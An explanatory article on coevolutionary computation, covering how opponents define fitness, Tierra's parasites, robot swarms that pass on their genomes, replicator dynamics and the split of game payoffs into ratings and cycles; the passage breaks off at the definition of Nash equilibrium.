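# Coevolutionary training: how opponents determine what an evolving system is selected for

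## What does it mean for opponents to define fitness?

Coevolutionary training methods produce computer programs, neural networks or strategies by making them compete with one another. A computer generates many candidates, runs contests between them, keeps the ones that do well and alters those to make new ones. The opponents also evolve, so the standard a candidate must meet keeps changing. Researchers have applied these methods to board games, robot control and sorting algorithms, and more recently to the written instructions that guide large language models.

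Most of these methods are evolutionary algorithms, search procedures modelled loosely on natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population, a set of candidates that may be random, and then repeats three steps. Variation makes new candidates, either by copying an old one with small random changes (mutation) or by joining parts of two parents (crossover). Evaluation gives each candidate a number, its fitness. Selection uses fitness to determine which candidates become parents and which ones the program deletes. The designer can use this process without knowing how to build a good candidate, as long as there is some way to tell better candidates from worse ones.

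Fitness is usually defined by an explicit fitness function, a rule fixed in advance that scores each candidate without reference to the others. Suppose each candidate is an order in which a delivery van could visit twenty towns. Its fitness is the length of the route, and shorter is better. A 400-kilometre route has the same fitness whatever other routes the population contains. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, describes fitness of this kind as a property of a point in the search space, the set of all possible candidates, which means that identical candidates always get the same score.

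### Fitness from contests

Coevolution changes the evaluation step and can leave the rest of the loop alone. Write A(i,j) for the payoff, the result that candidate i obtains in one contest with candidate j; let it be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The fitness of i is then its average payoff over the set O of opponents it meets, which come from the candidates now present:

$$f(i) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O} A(i,j)$$

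In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), for example, Reynolds evolved small programs that steered simulated vehicles in the children's game of tag. Two vehicles played for 25 time steps, one of them chasing as "it", and the roles switched whenever the chaser came within a vehicle's length of the other. A player's score was the share of steps it spent not being "it". Each new program played four games against each of six opponents picked at random from the population, and its fitness was its average score over those 24 games. A fitness of 50% meant that the program played about as well as the population at the time.

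Reynolds wrote down every rule of this contest, including how to score it, but no ranking of strategies, for instance that fleeing in a straight line beats turning at random. That ranking is the implicit fitness function. Selection applies it, but it comes out of the contests and appears nowhere in the program. Vehicles this simple have a known best strategy, which is to steer straight at the other player when chasing and straight away when fleeing. Reynolds used it as a yardstick when analysing the results, but a program's closeness to this optimum was, in Reynolds's word, "irrelevant" to its fitness.

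A small invented example shows how far the ranking can depend on who is present. Strategy X beats A and loses to B. Strategy Y beats B and loses to A. Put both in front of ten opponents:

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Fitness against eight As and two Bs | Fitness against two As and eight Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The ranking reverses, though neither X nor Y has changed. In general, if As make up a share p of the opponents, X has fitness p and Y has fitness 1 − p, so X ranks higher exactly when p is above one half. Selection also changes p. While As are common, X does well, partly at the expense of the As, which become rarer.

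One practical consequence is that scores go out of date as the opponents change. A fitness of 70% earned against last week's population may mean little this week, whereas a measurement such as the length of a route stays valid. Reynolds therefore removed programs at random half of the time, so that no program could survive indefinitely because of an old or lucky score.

The simple average is only one way to turn contest results into a fitness score. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), on strategies that language models write for adversarial games, uses a weighted sum, in which some opponents count for more than others. Schemes also differ in how many contests they need. In a population of 1,000, pairing everyone with everyone takes 499,500 contests, while giving each individual six opponents takes 6,000 and a knockout tournament takes 999. The schemes with fewer contests give a rougher estimate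 of the same average, or estimate something slightly different.

A contest can also have more than two sides. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which several programs share one simulated computer and try to crash each other. At every time step, the surviving programs split a fixed amount of fitness equally. If two programs fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor ends up with 1.5 units and the loser with 0.5. A program therefore gains both by surviving and by crashing the others, and its score depends on all the programs it competes against.

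### One population, two populations and self-play

Tag is an example of one-population coevolution, because any program can be any other's opponent. Many problems instead have two roles, such as predators and prey, attackers and defenders, or solutions and the tests used to find their flaws, and each role has its own population. Researchers often call the two sides hosts and parasites. The terms go back to Daniel Hillis's 1990 work on sorting networks, in which the parasites were lists of numbers that were hard to sort.

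*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two-population coevolution as two evolutionary algorithms that run independently except at the evaluation step. Its experiments pitted teams of attackers against teams of defenders on a simulated computer network. Each side had ten candidates, and every attacker met every defender, which made 100 pairings per generation. The results can be arranged in a grid with attackers as rows and defenders as columns. An attacker's fitness summarises its row, and a defender's fitness summarises its column. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) describes the same method of scoring for offensive and defensive strategies in a military simulation, where the two populations take turns to evolve.

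The second population can exist only to test the first. De Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* distinguishes learners, which are meant to solve the problem, from evaluators, which are tests used only to tell learners apart. In their method, an evaluator receives credit for each pair of learners on which it gets different results, so a test that every learner passes or every learner fails receives none.

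So far the two sides have had opposed interests, which makes the coevolution competitive. In cooperative coevolution they share an aim, and an individual's fitness depends on how well it works with partners. *New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2020) describes an example with two populations. One consists of 120-bit strings, and the other consists of rules for cutting a string into four numbers, the coefficients of an equation that has to fit some data. A string can't be evaluated without a rule, so the algorithm combines each string with the four fittest rules of the previous generation and averages the four results. Although the measure of fit to the data never changes, a string's fitness depends on which rules are in the other population, just as a tag player's fitness depends on its rivals.

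Self-play is a closely related method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Kumar and colleagues also count opponents related to the learner in other ways, and they credit self-play with advances from checkers and backgammon to Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The main difference from an evolutionary algorithm is usually the variation step. An evolutionary algorithm tries random changes and keeps what works, whereas self-play typically uses gradient learning, which calculates how to adjust each of a neural network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely.

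In both, the reward comes from payoffs against opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for StarCraft II, explains why ordinary reinforcement learning works in self-play: once the training procedure has picked an opponent, the learner can treat that opponent as part of its environment, like the terrain or the rules. The learner adapts to that environment, and the next opponent creates a different one. The expected reward still has the form of f(i) above, an average of payoffs over whichever opponents the training procedure picks.

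Recent work with language models combines features of self-play and evolutionary search. Kumar and colleagues call their Core War method self-play, but it uses evolutionary search, with a language model proposing the mutations. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) describes a negotiation experiment that evolved a population of twelve agents, all copies of one language model whose weights never changed. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and selection acted on those prompts.

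### Subjective and objective fitness

A candidate's subjective fitness is its result against its current opponents, and selection acts on this result. Its objective fitness is its quality by a standard that does not change with the population, where such a standard exists. Richter notes that one could in principle obtain objective fitness by combining the results of all possible interactions. This is rarely feasible for a real game, so researchers study the gap between subjective and objective fitness in toy problems.

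*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced the number game, a simple example. In its simplest form, each candidate is a number, here between 0 and 1, and the larger number wins. A candidate's objective fitness is its own value, and its subjective fitness is the fraction of sampled opponents it exceeds. If the opponents all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.4 and 0.9 both score 1, and selection favors neither. If the opponents all lie above 0.5, the 0.4 scores 0. When Richter drew 100 opponents from 400 spread evenly over the whole range, subjective fitness was close to objective fitness. However, evolving populations are seldom spread evenly, and samples in practice are usually much smaller.

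The number game has an objective standard because its contests are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar intransitive contest. With transitive contests that end only in a win or a loss, whoever beats Y also beats everything that Y beats, so no mixture of opponents can put Y ahead. The reversal in the table above therefore needed an intransitive contest, and the example does contain a loop: X beats A, A beats Y, Y beats B, and B beats X. (If margins of victory count towards the payoff, rankings can reverse even when the question of who beats whom is perfectly transitive, because one strategy may crush the As and another the Bs.)

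Average subjective fitness may also not show whether a population is improving. In Reynolds's game of tag, the two players' scores always add up to 1, since exactly one of them is "it" at any moment. If every player in a population meets every other, the average fitness must therefore be exactly one half, whether they all move about aimlessly or are all experts. Chong and colleagues make the same point about their negotiating agents, so they also tested each agent against a panel of opponents that they froze at the start and never used for selection.

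In the Red Queen effect, each side has to keep adapting just to hold its place because its opponents adapt too. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) summarises the pattern as a constant probability of extinction within a group, however long its members have already existed. Van Valen suggested that species gain no lasting safety from adapting because the species around them adapt as well. He took the name from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Confusingly, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) uses the same term when one side becomes so superior that neither can learn anything from the contest, which most researchers call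 disengagement.

### Why designers let opponents set the standard

Given these complications, a fixed score seems preferable where a good one exists, but often none does. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, defines coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems where no function for rating solutions is present or known. De Jong and Pollack give the example of chess. Rating a chess strategy in absolute terms is extremely difficult, but comparing two strategies only requires knowing the rules and having them play each other. One could instead test every candidate against an expert program, but as Reynolds points out, this requires having an expert before evolving one. Candidates may also evolve to exploit the way a single fixed expert plays.

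The other attraction is that the opponents tend to be about as good as the candidates they test. Early in one of Reynolds's runs, some programs simply drove straight ahead. When fleeing, they escaped between a quarter and a half of the time, depending on how good the pursuer was, and they spread. Among the pursuers, erratic "stumblers" that crept slowly towards their target survived by catching evaders that wandered aimlessly. A skilled opponent would probably have beaten nearly all of these programs, so their scores would have differed little. When they competed against one another, the slightly better ones scored higher, and selection could favor them.

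Late in training, a fixed test can become too easy. Chong and colleagues observe that once a language-model agent satisfies a fixed checker, the checker no longer provides a signal for improvement. *Beyond Static Evaluation* adds each new champion to the pool of opponents because a fixed evaluator can become outdated as strategies improve. Neither point shows that coevolution trains better or faster, and Chong and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no comparison with a fixed checker.

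Hemberg and colleagues compared evolution against fixed opponents with coevolution on their simulated network. When only one side evolved, against an opponent that never changed, its performance peaked higher and held up for longer. When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, with lower peaks and shallower troughs. These scores alone cannot establish which defender is better, because they measure performance against different opponents. The defender that evolved against one scripted attacker got its high score against that attacker, while the coevolved defender got its lower score against attackers that selection had been improving throughout.

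## What is selected for when there is no score at all?

In every method described so far, the designer specified how to score a result, and a separate part of the software acted on the scores. Some systems have neither scores nor a separate part to act on them. Their candidates copy themselves, or pass on their instructions when they meet, and the fit ones are those whose copies persist.

In 1989, Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation. In extrinsic adaptation, a specified fitness function governs evolution. In intrinsic adaptation, evolution happens "automatically" because many interacting parts of a system are evolving together. *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 2000) builds on this distinction, calling the first artificial selection and the second natural selection. When nobody supplies a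 score, selection pressure arises because individuals need something scarce, such as computer memory or processor time, to survive and reproduce (Taylor, *Creativity in Evolution*). Those that get more of it than their neighbors leave more copies, so fitness still depends on who the neighbors are.

### Tierra

The classic example is Tierra, which Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, built as a kind of evolution in a bottle. Its organisms are short computer programs. They share a block of memory, the "soup", which has room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first organism by hand. This ancestor is 80 instructions long and only copies itself:

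1. It searches for the markers at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy becomes an independent organism with its own simulated processor, and the parent goes back to step 2.

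Ray also wrote an operating system for the soup. A "slicer" gives each organism a short turn on the processor. Once memory is 80% full, a "reaper" starts deleting organisms, roughly oldest first, although programs that keep causing errors are deleted sooner. Random bit flips supply the variation. An organism can write only in its own memory, but it can read and execute code that belongs to others.

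After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 copies of the ancestor fill the soup and the reaper starts killing organisms. Parasites typically appear within the next few million instructions. They can arise because the ancestor's copying procedure is marked by the four bits 1100 and its end by 1110, so a single flipped bit turns one marker into the other. An organism with this mutation identifies its middle as its end and produces offspring of only 45 instructions, without a copying procedure. When one of these offspring tries to call the missing procedure, the search continues into neighboring memory. If there is a complete program within a few hundred instructions, the parasite runs that program's copying code and reproduces.

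Parasites can copy themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have about half as much to copy. They harm hosts only by competing with them for space and time. But a parasite has no fitness without a host within reach. If it copies twice as fast as a host when one is within reach, it reproduces faster overall only while that is the case more than half the time. As hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail and cause errors, which move them up the reaper's queue. The parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

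Resistant hosts evolved too, most of them 79 instructions long. Ray tested this resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two such hosts. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas in a soup of ancestors it persisted indefinitely. Biologists would call this a test of invasion fitness, which is how well a rare newcomer does among residents. Resistant hosts dominated some soups for long periods, but 51-instruction parasites occasionally invaded. Ray tried fifteen parasites of that length against one resistant host, and only one of them could coexist with it.

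Other hosts evolved into "hyper-parasites", which exploit the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors were closely related, and among them evolved 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Then 27-instruction cheaters evolved that captured control as it passed between two cooperating neighbors. Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, later obtained diverse communities of hosts and parasites in Avida, a system inspired by Tierra.

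At first, selection favored quick and error-free copying. Once parasites existed, it also favored resistance to them, then ways around that resistance. Ray concluded that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". In an experiment without mutation, Ray put hosts of twenty different lengths into a soup, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest were left. When Ray repeated the run with one type of parasite added, fifteen host lengths survived. That is a single comparison, but it fits the idea that parasites kept the shortest hosts from taking over.

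Ray had specified less than a fitness function and more than it may seem. Everything beyond the ancestor, Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger, came down to "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That physics included the slicer, which gave a program of length L a turn proportional to L raised to a power k. Copying a program takes an amount of work roughly proportional to L, so the number of copies it can make per turn is roughly

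$$\frac{L^k}{L} = L^{k-1}$$

Short programs have the advantage when the exponent k is below 1, and long ones do when it is above 1. At exactly 1, length makes no difference. In Ray's runs, small parasites multiplied under settings that favored small programs. When the settings favored large programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. Ray never scored a program for its length, but the choice of k had much the same effect.

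### Robots that pass on their genomes

*Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) presents mEDEA, an algorithm meant to let robots adapt to places their engineers don't know in advance, where nobody could write a sensible objective. Each robot has a genome of just over seventy numbers, most of them weights in a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movement. For 400 time steps, the robot drives around and broadcasts its genome to any other robot within a short distance. Then it deletes its own genome, picks one at random from those it has received, alters it slightly and runs it for the next 400 steps. A robot that has received nothing stands still until a genome reaches it.

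The pick is random, so no robot ever judges whether a genome is good. Selection arises because some genomes reach more robots than others. If robot r has received n(r) different genomes, each has a chance of 1/n(r) of taking it over. The expected number of robots that genome i will control in the next generation, in slightly altered form, is therefore

$$w(i) = \sum_{r \in R(i)} \frac{1}{n(r)}$$

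where R(i) is the set of robots that received i. A genome that reaches four robots can expect two successors if each of the four has received two genomes, but only half a successor if each has received eight. This implicit fitness function determines what spreads, though no part of the system computes it. As in tag, the average hides progress: the values of w add up to at most the number of robots, so when every robot is active their average cannot exceed one.

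Bredeche and Montanier identify two pressures on a genome. It has to keep its robot running, which they call the extrinsic motivation, and it has to reach other robots, which they call the intrinsic motivation. Both belong to intrinsic adaptation in Packard's sense, since neither comes from a specified fitness function. The two pressures can conflict, and the experiment was designed to make them do so. It began with 100 simulated robots in an arena with a few obstacles. The robots needed no energy, and a genome died out only if it reached no other robot. After 75 generations, robots began to use one unit of energy per time step. A full battery held 400 units, and robots had to collect food items that each supplied 100. Food grew back more slowly when more robots were active. A robot that ran out of energy lost its genome, and a simulated human helper recharged it so that it could receive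 another genome.

Over 100 runs, the number of active robots and the number of genomes each one received rose during the first phase, dropped when the rules changed and then quickly recovered. In three runs the whole population died out after the change. Before the change, the evolved robots avoided obstacles and explored little. Afterwards they traveled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out. Under some conditions they also steered towards food.

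The conflict showed in the robots' energy levels, as on average they collected only about as much as they used. Bredeche and Montanier did not find this surprising, because gathering extra food may leave less time for meeting other robots. Under these rules, a robot gains no copies from food beyond what it needs to keep going, though an engineer who wanted food gatherers might call the result poor. Bredeche and Montanier admit that it is hard to judge how good a compromise the robots found, since a good one may look mediocre both at gathering food and at meeting other robots. The opposite imbalance can also occur. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating* (2026) notes that mating through local encounters can favor clustering over exploration.

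Bredeche and Montanier staged "battles" to check that later genomes were better at spreading. They took ten genomes from ten different generations, gave each to ten robots, switched mutation off and counted the copies of each genome after 100 generations. Over more than 1,000 battles in each environment, genomes from later generations did better. This is good evidence that the genomes adapted to the rules of the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the robots became more useful. A follow-up, *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, ran the algorithm successfully on 20 real robots.

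It is generally difficult to ensure that intrinsic adaptation produces something useful. Ray cites the theorist Cariani's warning that if devices evolve their own criteria, those criteria could diverge from ours, and the devices might not serve our purposes. Later versions of mEDEA brought back a score for a similar reason. According to *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018), they added a fitness mechanism to regulate the trade-off between doing well on a fitness function and surviving.

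### The case for dropping the evaluation function

Channon and Damper give up the score because they want behaviors too complex for people to design, and they argue that a fitness function can select only for what someone has specified. Specifying such behavior may be no easier than building it. They cite a failed 1996 attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. The three researchers concluded that writing a fitness function that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand. Natural evolution has no such function. Organisms change the environment in which other organisms live, and this changes what counts as fit. Channon and Damper expect a system that works this way to be able to produce behavior beyond what its designers specified.

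Their own system, Geb, is a grid, usually 20 by 20, in which each square can hold one organism. Each organism's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which controls five actions: trying to reproduce with the organism in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. The networks also emit signals that neighbors can detect. Geb has no energy, no score and no reaper. An organism disappears only when another kills it or when a newborn takes its square.

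For the first ten or twenty thousand time steps, simple strategies such as always moving forward and killing dominated. Then, in every run, a species took over whose members turned in tight circles while trying to kill and reproduce at the same time. They used signals to keep one another moving, and attackers needed exact timing to reach them. Their killing left empty squares where other organisms could establish themselves. Some of these "rebels" evolved to detect the circling organisms' signals, turn towards the source and attack.

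Nobody had specified circling or signal tracking, so Geb did exceed its specification in an ordinary sense. Reynolds's game of tag also did so, even though it had a score, by producing strategies that Reynolds never described. Channon and Damper accept that scored evolution can surprise its designer, but they attribute such surprises to gaps in the observer's knowledge and so exclude them from what they call evolutionary emergence. To that extent, their conclusion follows from their definition.

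A better reason for dropping the score is that the contest itself can then change. In tag, only time spent not being "it" counts, and no mutation can change that. Taylor argues more generally that organisms coevolving under fixed rules cannot develop new games to play. In Tierra, running a neighbor's code became a way to reproduce faster, but later a program that did so could lose its processor. It is uncertain how far Geb's games kept changing. The numbers of organisms killing and reproducing continued to shift, which suggests that further species appeared, but Channon and Damper could not work out what the later organisms were doing.

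### What the designer still decides

Taylor doubts that Tierra's novelties were as spontaneous as they look, and argues that particular features of the system and of the way Ray wrote the ancestor made parasites very easy for evolution to find. Channon and Damper worked through the code and came to a similar view. They found that flipping one bit in the ancestor yields a parasite, and flipping one bit elsewhere yields a host that is both immune and a hyper-parasite. They also cite Skipper, who built a similar system called Computer Zoo and observed that parasites can evolve only where programs can execute one another's code. Ray therefore made parasitism possible by letting programs execute one another's code but not overwrite it.

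By 2000, according to Channon and Damper, no new kinds of behavior had been reported in Tierra for several years. They blame the brittleness of program code, in which most mutations do damage, so they chose neural networks for Geb. Taylor puts more weight on the narrow range of ways Tierra's programs can interact, but both explanations trace the lack of new behavior to a choice made by the designer.

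Channon and Damper concede that the rules for development and interaction in a system like theirs are "analogous to the fitness functions" of ordinary evolutionary algorithms. Geb's results support this. The world starts full, and organisms leave only when they are killed or replaced, so it is not very surprising that the first species to dominate in every run was one that killed and reproduced at once.

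Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, simulated a world where fitness was again only implicit. Changing how organisms reproduced had a large effect on the diversity of the strategies that evolved, while varying the energy supply and the density of obstacles had remarkably little. Tying reproduction closely to an individual's own survival could narrow the range of paths open to evolution, and separating the two could widen it.

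## Is there a hidden quantity that the population is climbing?

Nobody gave Ray's programs or Bredeche and Montanier's robots a score, but selection might still have been raising some quantity. An observer who found it could use it as a fitness function, remove the opponents and expect much the same outcome. Such a quantity exists only for contests with certain patterns of payoffs, and for simple models mathematicians have worked out which patterns those are.

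### The replicator equation

The usual starting point is the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of competing types change under selection. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, write it as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x\cdot Ax\right]$$

Here x_i is the share of the population that is of type i, and the shares add up to 1. The term (Ax)_i is type i's expected payoff against a random member of the population, which is A(i,1)x_1 + A(i,2)x_2 and so on. It is the same average as the fitness f(i) of a tag player, except that the opponents are the whole population rather than a sample of six. The term x·Ax is the average payoff of the population. The bracket measures how much better than average type i is doing, so type i's share grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The factor x_i appears because types reproduce by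 copying, so twice as many individuals make twice as many copies, and a type that has died out can't come back.

The equation's main idealisations include an infinite population, perfect mixing and no mutation (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2016, *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods*). It therefore describes selection among existing types but not the variation that supplies new ones. It also applies outside biology. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, describe it as the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights update, a widely studied learning algorithm.

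### Contests with a hidden score

Suppose that each type has a rating r_i and that the payoff in any contest is the difference between the two ratings, A(i,j) = r_i − r_j. Write r̄ for the population's average rating. Type i then expects a payoff of r_i − r̄, the average payoff is zero, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

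The sum on the right is the variance of the ratings. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when everyone has the same rating. The average rating therefore rises until the best type has taken over. If half the population starts with a rating of 2 and half with a rating of 0, those rated 2 outnumber those rated 0 by about 7.4 to 1 after one unit of time. In a game like this, r is a hidden score, and selection raises its average even if no one has measured it.

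Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call such games transitive and point out that the choice of opponent doesn't affect which candidate is best. Their definition is stricter than the ordinary one because it fixes the margins as well as who beats whom. The Elo system for rating chess players relaxes the condition on margins by making the chance of winning an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. A higher-rated type still does better against every opponent, so the average rating still rises, though no longer at a rate equal to the variance.

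The average payoff, however, stays flat, as it did in tag. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players choose from the same strategies and whatever one gains the other loses, so A(i,j) = −A(j,i) and the average payoff x·Ax is zero for any mixture x of types. Even when one of these games has a hidden quantity, it can't be average fitness.

### Contests without one

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. Rock's expected payoff is then the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and the other two follow the same pattern:

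$$\frac{\dot x_R}{x_R} = x_S - x_P, \qquad \frac{\dot x_P}{x_P} = x_R - x_S, \qquad \frac{\dot x_S}{x_S} = x_P - x_R$$

The three growth rates add up to zero. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, the product of the three shares never changes. *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) also gives this conservation law. In a population with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the product is 0.024. Paper grows at first and scissors shrinks, and the population travels round a closed loop, passing through 60% paper, then 60% scissors, then 60% rock again. It can never settle at equal shares, because the product there is 1/27, or about 0.037, and it can never lose a type, because the product would then be zero.

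The loop rules out any hidden quantity, however complicated, that the population is always climbing. A quantity that rose at every moment would be higher at the end of a lap than at the start, but the population ends each lap in the state it started from.

Perfect loops do require wins and losses to cancel exactly. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general result. When the stakes are the same in all three pairings, the population spirals outwards if a loss subtracts more than a win adds, and each type in turn comes closer to taking over. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the population spirals inwards to equal shares, and the product of the shares rises all the way. The population is then climbing a quantity, but that quantity is a property of the mixture and gives no reason to call paper better than rock.

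A finite population can't spiral outwards forever. Adami and colleagues simulated 1,024 individuals in a game where a loss counted for 2 and a win for 1, and only scissors survived. Chance determines which type survives such a run, so an observer who saw only the outcome might wrongly conclude that the survivor was superior.

### Splitting a payoff table into ratings and a cycle

Few games are as pure as these. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split the payoff table of any symmetric zero-sum game into a part that ratings explain and a part that they don't. Each player's rating is the average of its row in the table, counting a zero for the game against itself. What remains after subtracting the rating differences is the cyclic part C:

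$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A(i,j), \qquad A(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + C(i,j)$$

In the cyclic part every player's gains and losses cancel out.

Suppose player 1 beats player 2 by 4, player 2 beats player 3 by 4, and player 3 beats player 1 by 1. Player 1's row is 0, 4 and −1, which averages to 1. Player 2's row is −4, 0 and 4, which averages to 0, and player 3's row is 1, −4 and 0, which averages to −1.

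| Contest | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 against 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 against 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each win is by 3. Going by the ratings alone, the lowest-rated player, player 3, should lose to the highest-rated, player 1, by 2. The cycle shifts the result by 3, so player 3 wins by 1 instead. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add. Over the three contests, the squared margins total 33, of which the ratings account for 6 and the cycle for 27.

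Selection in this game doesn't always raise the average rating. The average changes at the rate 4x_2(x_1 + x_3) − 2x_1x_3, which is negative when player 2 is rare enough. For example, it falls when the population is 45% player 1, 10% player 2 and 45% player 3. The population circles around a mixture of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, in which the lowest-rated type is as common as the highest-rated one.

The ratings also depend on who is in the table. Adding an exact copy of player 3 changes the row averages to 0.5 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and −0.75 for each copy of player 3. This moves player 2 to the top, although nobody's play has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats can inflate the agent's Elo rating in the same way, and that this can mislead training methods that rely on such ratings.

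Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to capture the cyclic part of the results, the predicted winner was correct in all three.

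A game can have a cyclic part even when it contains no loop. Suppose that player 1 beats players 2 and 3, player 2 beats player 3, and every win counts as 1. This game is transitive in the ordinary sense. Yet the ratings are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which put player 1 ahead of player 3 by 4/3 when the true payoff is 1, and leave a cyclic part of strength 1/3. The ratings fail here only because the margins are not additive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues in its subtitle that real-world games are "transitive, not additive", and its method does not force the transitive part to take the form of an Elo score. A large cyclic part therefore shows that rating differences can't explain the payoffs, but finding out whether a hidden ranking exists still requires checking who beats whom.

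Measuring cycles also takes more data than measuring ratings. In the simulations of *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), estimates of the balance between the transitive and cyclic parts settled more slowly in cyclic games. In a transitive game, results between different pairs of players carry similar information.

### Climbing towards a worse payoff

Outside zero-sum games the average payoff can change, and selection can push it either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Give both players 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a population with a share p of cooperators, the expected payoffs are

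$$\text{cooperator: } 3p, \qquad \text{defector: } 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{average: } 1 + 3p - p^2$$

Defectors always score 1 + p more than cooperators, where p is the fraction of cooperators in the population, so cooperators decline towards zero. When 90% of the population cooperates, the expected payoff is 2.7 for a cooperator and 4.6 for a defector. When only 10% cooperates, these fall to 0.3 and 1.4. Selection therefore lowers the payoff of both types, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1.

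This game has a hidden score that selection steadily increases, because defection ranks above cooperation against every possible population. But the score measures an advantage over the others present, so a population of high scorers may still do badly.

The opposite happens when both players always receive the same payoff, as in cooperative coevolution. Hofbauer and Sigmund call these partnership games. Under the replicator equation, the average payoff in such a game never falls, but it may stop rising before it reaches the highest possible value. If two players get 1 for both driving on the left, 2 for both driving on the right and nothing otherwise, driving on the left spreads whenever more than two thirds of the population already do it.

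Hofbauer and Sigmund also give a test that covers all these cases. Take any three types i, j and k, and add up the payoffs round the triangle in one direction and then in the other:

$$A(i,j) + A(j,k) + A(k,i) = A(i,k) + A(k,j) + A(j,i)$$

If the sums agree for every three types, the replicator equation describes steepest ascent on a single surface, given a suitable way of measuring distance. Partnership games pass this test, and any game with only two types, including the prisoner's dilemma, passes trivially. A symmetric zero-sum game passes only if every payoff equals the difference between the two players' ratings. The three-player example fails because its sums are 9 and −9. A game that fails may still have a quantity that always rises. In the game where every win counts as 1, for example, the triangle sums are 1 and −1, but player 1's share always grows.

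### Equilibrium and stability

Where there is no best strategy, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game this is a strategy, or a mixture of strategies, to which no strategy is a better reply than itself. In symbols, x* is an equilibrium if

$$z\cdot Ax^* \le x^*\cdot Ax^* \quad\text{for every mixture } z$$

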